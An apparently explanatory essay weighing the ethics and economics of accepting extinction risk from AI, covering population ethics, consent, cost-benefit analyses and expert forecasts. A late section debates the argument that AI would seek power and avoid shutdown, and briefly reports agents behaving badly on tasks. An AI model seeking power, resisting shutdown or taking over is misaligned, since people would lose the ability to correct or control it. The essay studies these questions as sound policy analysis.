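Günther Anders thought the problem lay in people's limited imagination. Fuchs's *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* describes his "Promethean gap" as the gap between what people can produce with technology and what their other capacities can keep up with. An essay by Dawsey (2026) quotes Anders's example from 1956 that people can bomb hundreds of thousands but "cannot sufficiently mourn them or feel remorse". That year Anders wrote in Dissent (1956) that "all men are mortal" had given way to a new proposition, that mankind as a whole can be exterminated. He wanted people to train themselves to feel a fear as large as the danger, and The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him telling them to "have the courage to be afraid". If Anders was right, people may already have adequate moral principles but not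 feel their force.

The American journalist Jonathan Schell tried to close that gap in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He argued that a nuclear war that ended humanity would kill billions of people and also cause a "second death", that of the species, which would cut off everyone who might have come later. Schell accepted that nobody knew whether a nuclear war would go that far, but he thought the possibility was enough, because a fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. That reasoning applies to any fraction, however, so a one in a trillion chance of extinction would demand as much attention as a 50% chance. A better argument would need to address how much the second death adds to the first.

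### How much the unborn count

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit separates the loss of lives from the loss of humanity's future by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and extinction. With eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill the remaining 80 million as well. Someone who counts only deaths must therefore think the step from peace to war is 99 times worse than the step from war to extinction. Parfit thought the second step was worse, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. A utilitarian could agree because of the happiness that would be lost. Parfit thought that someone who cared more about science, art or justice could agree too, since these have hardly begun.

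Most people don't share his judgment at first. When psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public to make the comparison in a 2019 study, under a quarter judged extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to roughly three quarters when the question described a very good long future for the survivors. So some of the disagreement is about what the future will be like rather than how much it matters.

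Parfit's ranking follows most directly from the *total view*, on which the best outcome has the most total wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. If a billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10 million billion future lives, or 10<sup>16</sup>. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. His larger estimates, which include settlement of other planets and digital minds, have more than fifty digits.

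For the developer with the 1% risk, the expected loss is 80 million people now living and 100 trillion future lives. No ordinary commercial benefit comes near that. But the total view does not prohibit such risks outright, as Jonas does. If the system would remove other dangers that had a 2% chance of ending humanity, launching it would be right, provided the developer had no safer way to remove them. The total view also implies what Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion", that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members are all very happy.

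*Person-affecting views* avoid that conclusion by holding that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The philosopher Jan Narveson put the idea as a preference for making people happy over making happy people. On these views, extinction does not deprive the people who would have been born later of anything, because they never exist. Extinction is terrible because eight billion people die, and Parfit's second step adds only the deaths of the last 80 million. These views have an awkward implication for the slow environmental ruin that worried Jonas most. A policy of burning all the coal would change where people live and whom they marry, so different children would be born. If their lives were worth living, it would be hard to say the policy was bad for them, because they would not exist without it.

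In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what such a view implies for AI. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. At a 1% risk, people could expect 1,386 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to a third. Bostrom compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about a risky operation, rather than to the more common Russian roulette, because 170,000 people already die every day.

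The answer depends heavily on the promised benefit. If the technology did not extend life, a 1% risk of extinction would shorten each person's life by about five months on average, a large loss in exchange for better software. The average also doesn't show who gains. A bargain that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would slightly raise average life expectancy, but few would call it a good one. Bostrom's simplest calculation shows what lengthens lives on average, not what is acceptable, though his later models partly account for how the gains are distributed. He deliberately leaves out future generations.

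In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion that shares the paper's title, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant expected people to cite the calculation to support a vague sense that faster is better. Someone replied by defending the person-affecting stance only as one component of a more plausible view. That limit is sensible, since most living people also care about what happens after they die. Parents want their grandchildren to have lives, and a scientist may hope that others will finish her work.

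### Risk without consent

Bostrom's patient decides for himself whether to have surgery, but a surgeon who operated on someone who had refused would commit assault, even if the operation had a 99% chance of success. The developer would in effect operate on eight billion people, many of them healthy, without asking most of them.

A right against any risk of death would rule out too much, however, including driving, which slightly endangers pedestrians. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most people use roads or goods that travel on them, and the law limits how dangerously anyone may drive. The AI launch would probably not meet it, because a farmer in Bolivia would run the same risk of death as the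 company's founders but could not count on a comparable share of the gains. The risk is also very large by ordinary standards. Britain's safety regulator generally treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that members of the public should have to bear from an industrial activity. The launch would impose a hundred times that risk on everyone at once.

Under *contractualism*, as T. M. Scanlon set it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon compares one person's objection with another's and does not add them up. In a 2017 article, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that people who never exist cannot reject anything, so causing extinction is wrong because of the early or painful death of people who do exist and the distress it causes them.

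Contractualists could disagree about the 1% launch. Some discount an objection by the probability of the harm, so a healthy 30-year-old's complaint is about a 1% risk of losing perhaps fifty years. A dying patient whom the new medicine might save may well have a stronger complaint against delay. Others refuse to discount, because anyone the launch killed would lose everything. Their position protects people better but is hard to apply consistently, because even useful activities such as air freight sometimes kill people on the ground.

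The developer could not get everyone's consent, because unanimity among eight billion people is impossible. If one refusal were enough to stop any risky project, hardly any could go ahead. Whether a vote or a treaty could stand in for personal consent is a political question. Chernilo quotes Jonas's argument that even agreement among all the living would not be enough, because future people cannot consent to their own nonexistence and nobody may presume that they would. Jonas accepted that an individual might sometimes have a right to suicide, but he denied that humanity could ever have one.

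Consent matters more because decision makers have interests of their own. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though any such estimate is very speculative. Selfish decision makers who value their own survival would accept even more risk. Better safety techniques might fail to reduce the overall danger, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

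### Is a new ethics necessary?

A critic of Jonas can grant nearly everything he says about technology and still deny that it calls for new principles. Killing eight billion people is wrong on every ordinary moral view, for the same reasons that killing one is wrong. If an act endangers everyone alive, then everyone is a neighbour in the traditional moral sense. People also don't need a theory of future generations to condemn recklessness. A man who points a revolver with a hundred chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun does something seriously wrong, even if the gun doesn't fire. The online guide *Nick Bostrom an introduction* gives "First, don't die" as the common-sense view.

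Jonas's history is also too simple. Chernilo points out that Kant called it a crime against human nature to prevent later generations from making their own decisions through public reasoning. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that when people live does not affect the value of their happiness. He thought that for a utilitarian, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. So seventy years before the atomic bomb, philosophers could already condemn human extinction, even if it involved no killing.

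Jonas's argument is stronger when no one person does the killing. Thousands of engineers, investors and customers may each contribute a little to a dangerous system without any of them breaking the rule against murder. The same is true of the gradual environmental damage that was his main subject. But the law already holds companies responsible for what their employees do together, and governments already regulate pollution that millions of people contribute to. Extending familiar ideas about responsibility in these ways is difficult, but governments can do it without agreeing on whether humanity has a duty to exist.

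Jonas thought sudden catastrophes were easier to prevent than slow ones. Dinneen reports that he believed ordinary fear for one's own life could largely prevent nuclear war, and that people needed to cultivate a new sort of fear only for slow, distant dangers. An AI system that might kill everyone within a few years is a sudden danger, like nuclear war. But ordinary fear did not stop the nuclear arms race. The governments that built the weapons already believed that killing whole populations was wrong. They thought that threatening to do it would keep the peace, and perhaps, as Anders would say, they could not really picture what they were threatening. They failed to apply a principle they already held, and adopting another would probably not have helped.

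The critic's argument is also limited, because the developer is risking everyone's death for something valuable, not killing everyone deliberately. Every ordinary view condemns the deliberate killing, but ordinary views differ about when people may take such a risk. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation and Hansson's right against unfair risk both start from moral ideas that most people hold, yet they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same launch.

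### Cases that divide the theories

The theories disagree most clearly when nobody dies early. Suppose a harmless gas made everyone infertile, and the last people lived out comfortable lives. On the total view, this would be almost as bad as a massacre. Jonas would forbid it even if everyone had agreed to it. On a person-affecting view, releasing the gas without consent would gravely wrong those who wanted children, but if everyone had freely agreed, it is hard to say who would have a complaint. Samuel Scheffler suggested in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the last generation would lose more than it expected, because much of what people do, from cancer research to composing music, would seem pointless to many of them without successors. His suggestion brings the theories closer together, but they still differ because the loss he describes would end with the last person.

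These moral principles also disagree about very small probabilities. Imagine a physics experiment with a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. If we count only people now alive, the expected loss is eight deaths, which a hospital might prevent with a modest budget. If we count Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, it is ten million, and the experiment looks indefensible. A contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability would find that nobody had a serious one, since people run greater risks on the way to work. Jonas's rule against staking humanity would forbid the experiment, but taken literally it would forbid much else, because almost any new activity has some conceivable path to disaster. Some philosophers who accept the total view are also uneasy about this kind of calculation, because a roughly guessed probability multiplied by an enormous number of lives could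 outweigh any known harm.

An actual developer most needs to know how long it is worth waiting to reduce the risk. Suppose that waiting would remove the whole 1% risk. In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that for a utilitarian who counts all future lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In his 2026 model, which counts only the living and assumes a constant death rate, people lose about one fortieth of what they hope to gain for each year of waiting, so it would be worth waiting about five months.

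Bostrom's 2026 model favours a longer delay if the initial risk is higher, though the best delay typically stays below ten years unless that risk is very high and safety research makes slow progress. The best delay can also be longer if people value distant years of life less than near ones. If the risk is extreme and safety research achieves almost nothing, the model favours never launching AI. Under many other assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. If a government delayed AI for twenty years to remove a 1% risk, the delay would be far too long by the standard of the 2026 model but a very small sacrifice by that of the 2003 paper.

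## Can cost-benefit analysis deal with extinction?

Officials have to make decisions before philosophers agree on how much future generations count. When American agencies decide how strict to make a rule on car safety or air pollution, they mostly avoid the dispute by estimating what people now alive would pay for a lower risk of death. Some economists and philosophers think the same method would justify governments spending far more to prevent extinction than they do today.

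### What a lower risk of death is worth

Suppose a safer road junction would cut each of 10,000 residents' chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. On average, it would prevent one death, though nobody could say whose. If each resident would pay $1,000 for the junction, the total would be $10 million, which economists call the value of a statistical life. This figure reflects what people would pay for many small reductions in risk, not a sum for which anyone would give up their own life.

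Economists estimate the $1,000 by surveying people or by looking at real choices, such as how much people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra firms pay workers to do dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on the wage evidence. For 2021, the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits outweighed the costs. In 1993 President Clinton ordered them to consider benefits that are hard to quantify as well, and his order is still in force. *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) describes how officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Obama compared industry's costs with the value of preventing asthma attacks, heart disease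 and early deaths.

The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he thought conservative. If a particle collider had a 1 in 10 million chance each year of destroying the Earth, the expected loss would be $60 million a year, which a government could compare with the value of the collider's research.

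### A calculation that leaves out the future

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the most detailed case that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for this century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, and arrive at a risk of about 1.85% over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

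They propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. The items they price come to about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI. They round the total up to less than $400 billion. The benefits work out as follows:

1. The package cuts the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since the catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
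2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Analysts count a later benefit as worth less than the same benefit now. At 7% a year for ten years, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test comfortably, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. It would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. The AI part alone, at $10 billion, would break even if it cut the risk by only 0.0015 points.

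The 0.1-point reduction in risk is the authors' judgement. They ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds consistent with the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. With a 0.5-point reduction, the $11.8 million value and a 3% discount rate, the benefits exceed the costs more than twentyfold. But neither the 0.1 nor the 0.5 comes from a study of what vaccines, treaties or AI research would achieve. If the decade's risk were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

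The case for the pandemic measures is firmer than the case for AI safety research because it can draw on a record of past pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost, even if nobody ever engineered a deadlier virus.

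### Why not count future generations?

Shulman and Thornley think Bostrom's estimate of future lives makes the case for prevention too strong for a government to use. A government that relied on the estimate ought to accept almost any burden on living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky fields, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization, and cut pensions and medical care to find the money. Voters would soon remove that government. A government that instead bases its policies on what citizens are willing to pay tends not to ask much more of them than is in their own interest.

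Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments would give up little safety by ignoring the larger numbers. Many of the best measures against extinction, such as biosecurity, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because they save people now alive. The remaining measures would add less, partly because precautions overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that, if it does, it ends humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If wastewater monitoring has already halved the second chance, they cut it by only a quarter of a point.

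Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, would do little for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for these projects on how much citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects.

The overlap is plausible for two defences against the same virus, but less clear for AI. If the most effective way to reduce the danger is to slow the technology down, the losses in medicines and income could be very large, and Shulman and Thornley themselves list very cautious regulation among the burdens that voters would reject. A longtermist government and an ordinary one might then choose quite different policies.

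### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, published in a journal in 2024), the economist Charles Jones studies whether to use AI at all by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra income stops making life better. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. Another assumption is that wellbeing has a ceiling, and in one of Jones's versions an average American has already reached six-sevenths of it.

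In Jones's simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". An average American values a year of life at about six years' consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds. As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption. When a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the risk cancels out the 10% gain, and they should stop using AI.

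With logarithmic utility, people stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. With the ceiling just described, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, after running a 4% risk of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead, they should never start under either assumption, because the cost is 12% and the gain is 10%.

Jones's second model treats the launch as a single gamble. Success raises growth from 2% a year to 10% or, in an extreme case, delivers unlimited consumption at once. It may also raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

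| Value of extra income | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Ceiling on wellbeing | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Ceiling closer to today's level | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, but longer lives justify a great deal, as they did in Bostrom's 2026 calculation. The developer with a 1% risk would pass in every case. But the table only compares launching with never launching, and Jones notes that waiting until the technology is safer may be better than either. *'The AI Dilemma'*, Tom Houlden's online extension of the paper, allows for a pause and for growth without AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks. The model also gives everyone the same gains. Jones points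 out that poor people should be more willing to gamble because extra income matters more to them, but this applies only if they receive that income.

### How much to spend on prevention

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. It begins with a comparison to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's national income by limiting economic activity in response. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the annual US income per person of about $85,000.

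Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years and gives no weight to future generations. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending one year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the optimal share to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The optimal share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was small or prevention was ineffective. In January 2026, he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

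The $100,000 value for lowering a person's risk by one percentage point is straightforward, but the spending figures are hard to reconcile with it. In the main case, spending a year's national income would cost each person $85,000 and lower each person's risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, would return only about 40 cents each. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the benefits of ten years' spending with one year's lost consumption. If so, correcting this would leave no reason to spend anything in the main case.

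The result therefore depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 per person. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package lowers risk at a rate of about $22,000 per person for each point, while Jones's main case implies at least $245,000. These figures differ more than tenfold, partly because the papers cover different dangers, and neither paper has direct evidence for its figure.

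### Objections to the prices

People want much more money per unit of risk as the risk grows, so a value taken from dangerous jobs may not apply to the death of everyone. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million to die tomorrow. Shulman and Thornley can answer this objection well in their own case, because their package changes each person's risk by only about 1 in 1,800 over a decade. The answer is weaker for the developer's launch, which would impose a 1 in 100 risk all at once. People also usually demand more money to accept a new danger than they would pay to remove an existing one, so $100,000 each is probably too little.

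Adding up individual risks also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. The risk to any one person is the same, but Jones acknowledges that many people feel extinction is worse. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, adds that the sum leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Defenders can reply that their total is a minimum, which is enough to approve a precaution that passes the cost-benefit test. But a minimum cannot show that a precaution that fails the test isn't worthwhile, or that a gamble on faster growth is worth taking.

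Discounting makes the future count for even less. It is reasonable for money, since a dollar invested today will buy more later, but it has strange results for lives. At 7% a year, preventing a death a century from now is worth about $11,500 instead of $10 million. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh said in a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), that at 5% a year Christopher Columbus would count for more than all eight billion people alive today. Discounting hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's result, because they look only ten years ahead and the spending they propose still passes the cost-benefit test at 7%. It matters far more to anyone who wants to count later generations. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a rate of zero in its main model, because the usual rates are so much higher than the yearly chance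 of catastrophe that they would obscure its effect.

However, a low discount rate does not always favour caution. In Jones's model of unlimited consumption with a ceiling on wellbeing, a lower rate cuts the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because it gives more weight to the longer lives of every later generation.

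The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem in 2009 while studying climate change. His "dismal theorem" starts from the fact that scientists have limited data, so they are unsure even how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Once they allow for this uncertainty, the probability of worse outcomes falls only slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail. In a standard economic formula, the harm from losing a little more grows without limit as people approach having nothing. An analyst multiplies each harm by its probability and adds up the results. If harm grows faster than probability falls, the total is infinite.

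Suppose each step up in severity makes a disaster ten times less likely but a hundred times more harmful. A 10% chance of losing 1 unit adds 0.1 to the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing 100 adds 1, and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 adds 10. The disasters nobody has observed then dominate the total. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome, and an analyst could no longer rank one precaution above another.

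William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs special assumptions, including an unlimited loss, and that people don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. An analyst can set a limit, such as $80,000 trillion for eight billion lives at $10 million each. The expected loss is then finite, but it may depend heavily on the limit and on the probability of the worst cases. Shulman and Thornley avoid the theorem by choosing a single probability and a minimum number of deaths, which lets them do the calculation but leaves the probability just as uncertain.

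Critics can therefore say that the inputs are guesses. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, answers that officials cannot avoid guessing. Someone at a road crossing must either walk or wait, and either choice implies a view of the danger. Posner worked backwards from spending to the probability it implies. A government that refuses to spend $6 million a year to remove a danger that would cost $600 trillion is acting as if the yearly chance were below 1 in 100 million, and its officials can be asked to defend that figure. This helps expose neglect, but it doesn't settle how far anyone should trust such probabilities. Phillips-Robins wants agencies to give written reasons alongside the numbers.

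### Risks that no agency analyses

Even if economists agreed on every number, American officials might never do a cost-benefit analysis of an extinction risk. An agency analyses costs and benefits after it decides to propose a rule. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews the analysis, and a court may review it later if someone sues. A decision to do nothing rarely leads to analysis or review. Livermore argues that the system works well for stopping unwise rules but poorly for identifying missing ones. This weakness is tolerable for car safety, which has an agency with a clear legal duty and long experience. But in 2022 he could find no agency that led on advanced AI as the EPA does on pollution, so nobody was responsible for proposing rules for OIRA to review.

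OIRA has sometimes urged agencies to act on its own initiative. Under President George W. Bush, it sent them about a dozen public "prompt letters", including one urging the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Livermore proposes extending this practice into a regular Catastrophic Risk Review. OIRA and other agencies would list the dangers, invite public comment, and look for measures worth their cost, including research subsidies and new laws. He warns that OIRA is already short of staff and would need more money. Where no agency has the legal power to act, the review could only make recommendations to Congress.

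Phillips-Robins proposed adding guidance on catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for analysing regulations. Under this guidance, agencies would estimate costs and benefits even when the probabilities are very uncertain, rather than follow the precautionary principle. He also proposed a separate presidential order requiring agencies to report each year on the extreme risks in their field, with expert estimates and proposals for reducing them.

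The budget office revised the circular in November 2023, dropping the 7% discount rate and setting rates that started at 2% and fell to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, which Phillips-Robins had wanted to amend. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, still argues for an update, with some caveats.

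Agencies have meanwhile become less willing to put a value on uncertain benefits. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency said the old figures made the benefits look more certain than the evidence supported. McCabe objects that this removes one side of the comparison. An agency that finds these benefits too uncertain to price, after decades of research on air pollution and health, is unlikely to accept a price for preventing an AI disaster.

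A new safety rule may face a further obstacle even if its benefits far exceed its costs. In April 2026 the Transportation Department issued a procedural rule that requires officials to name at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation (National Law Review, *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*, 2026).

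## How can policy use probabilities that nobody can measure?

The cost-benefit calculations for AI all begin with a probability that somebody has to supply. Shulman and Thornley took theirs from Ord, and Jones admitted that he had made his up. Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI is also a judgement. He starts from a rough expert consensus that AI has an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task this century, and then judges how likely such systems would be to take over humanity's future. He warns that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

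### Where the numbers come from

Surveys draw on many people's judgements instead of one person's. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI, the median rose to 10%, which makes little sense because the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer.

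The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more demanding method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, mostly about politics and economics. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers could reward accuracy only on questions whose answers would soon be known, so for extinction they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, hoping that careful thinkers would tend to converge on the truth.

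In one forecasting exercise, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The specialists also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call this the best exercise of its kind but reject its results.

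In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of argument hardly changed participants' minds. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. One explanation in the paper is that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no early result can prove them wrong.

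In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes. After weeks of discussion, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still about 0.1%, and the worried group's was about 20%. But over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave about a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the worried group gave 40%, so much of the disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong.

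The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 of the tournament's questions that had been resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. These results are a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who insists on using such forecasts should prefer the superforecasters'.

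The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026. It asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, rather than about extinction. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it advances rapidly. The institute's summary gives no matching figure for superforecasters, but on other questions the two groups are now close. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups expect AI to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work by about mid-century, so any remaining disagreement about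 extinction is probably not because one group expects much weaker AI.

### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy, however many people contribute to them. Forecasters lack a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases such as a motor insurer's records of drivers. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI catastrophe, but none of these helps anyone judge how likely companies are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

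A good theory can help people estimate the probability of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has seen an asteroid large enough to end civilisation hit the Earth, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. There is no comparable theory for the danger from AI, because it depends on future inventions and on what companies and governments do.

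The nearest thing to a theory is the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, since power helps with nearly everything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this does not show an AI would seek enough power to overthrow humanity. He doesn't rob banks, even though money would help with many of his goals, because he also cares about other people and the law. The computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that developers do not assign rewards at random, so a count of possible rewards is weak evidence about the AI they will build.

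Thorstad is less convincing when he cites a chatbot that refused, in conversation, to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A system can describe the right conduct and still behave badly when it has a task to complete, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But his main objection supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody can use the argument to calculate that the risk is 3% rather than 0.3% while philosophers still dispute whether the argument works.

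Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past success is little reason to trust forecasters who cannot explain their estimates of very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true odds, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. The same rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

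Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They acknowledge that there are also reasons for underestimates, but set these aside. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could accept, so anyone who wants restrictions has to justify the estimate. They would reject limits on AI development that depend on a high estimate, and adopt policies that are worth having even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

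### Deciding anyway

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared, pointed out that uncertainty affects arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast about an event with no precedent, so they cannot consistently make it with confidence while telling everyone else to stop making such forecasts. Developers may have to justify themselves as well as regulators, since launching a dangerous system imposes risk on people who never agreed to it.

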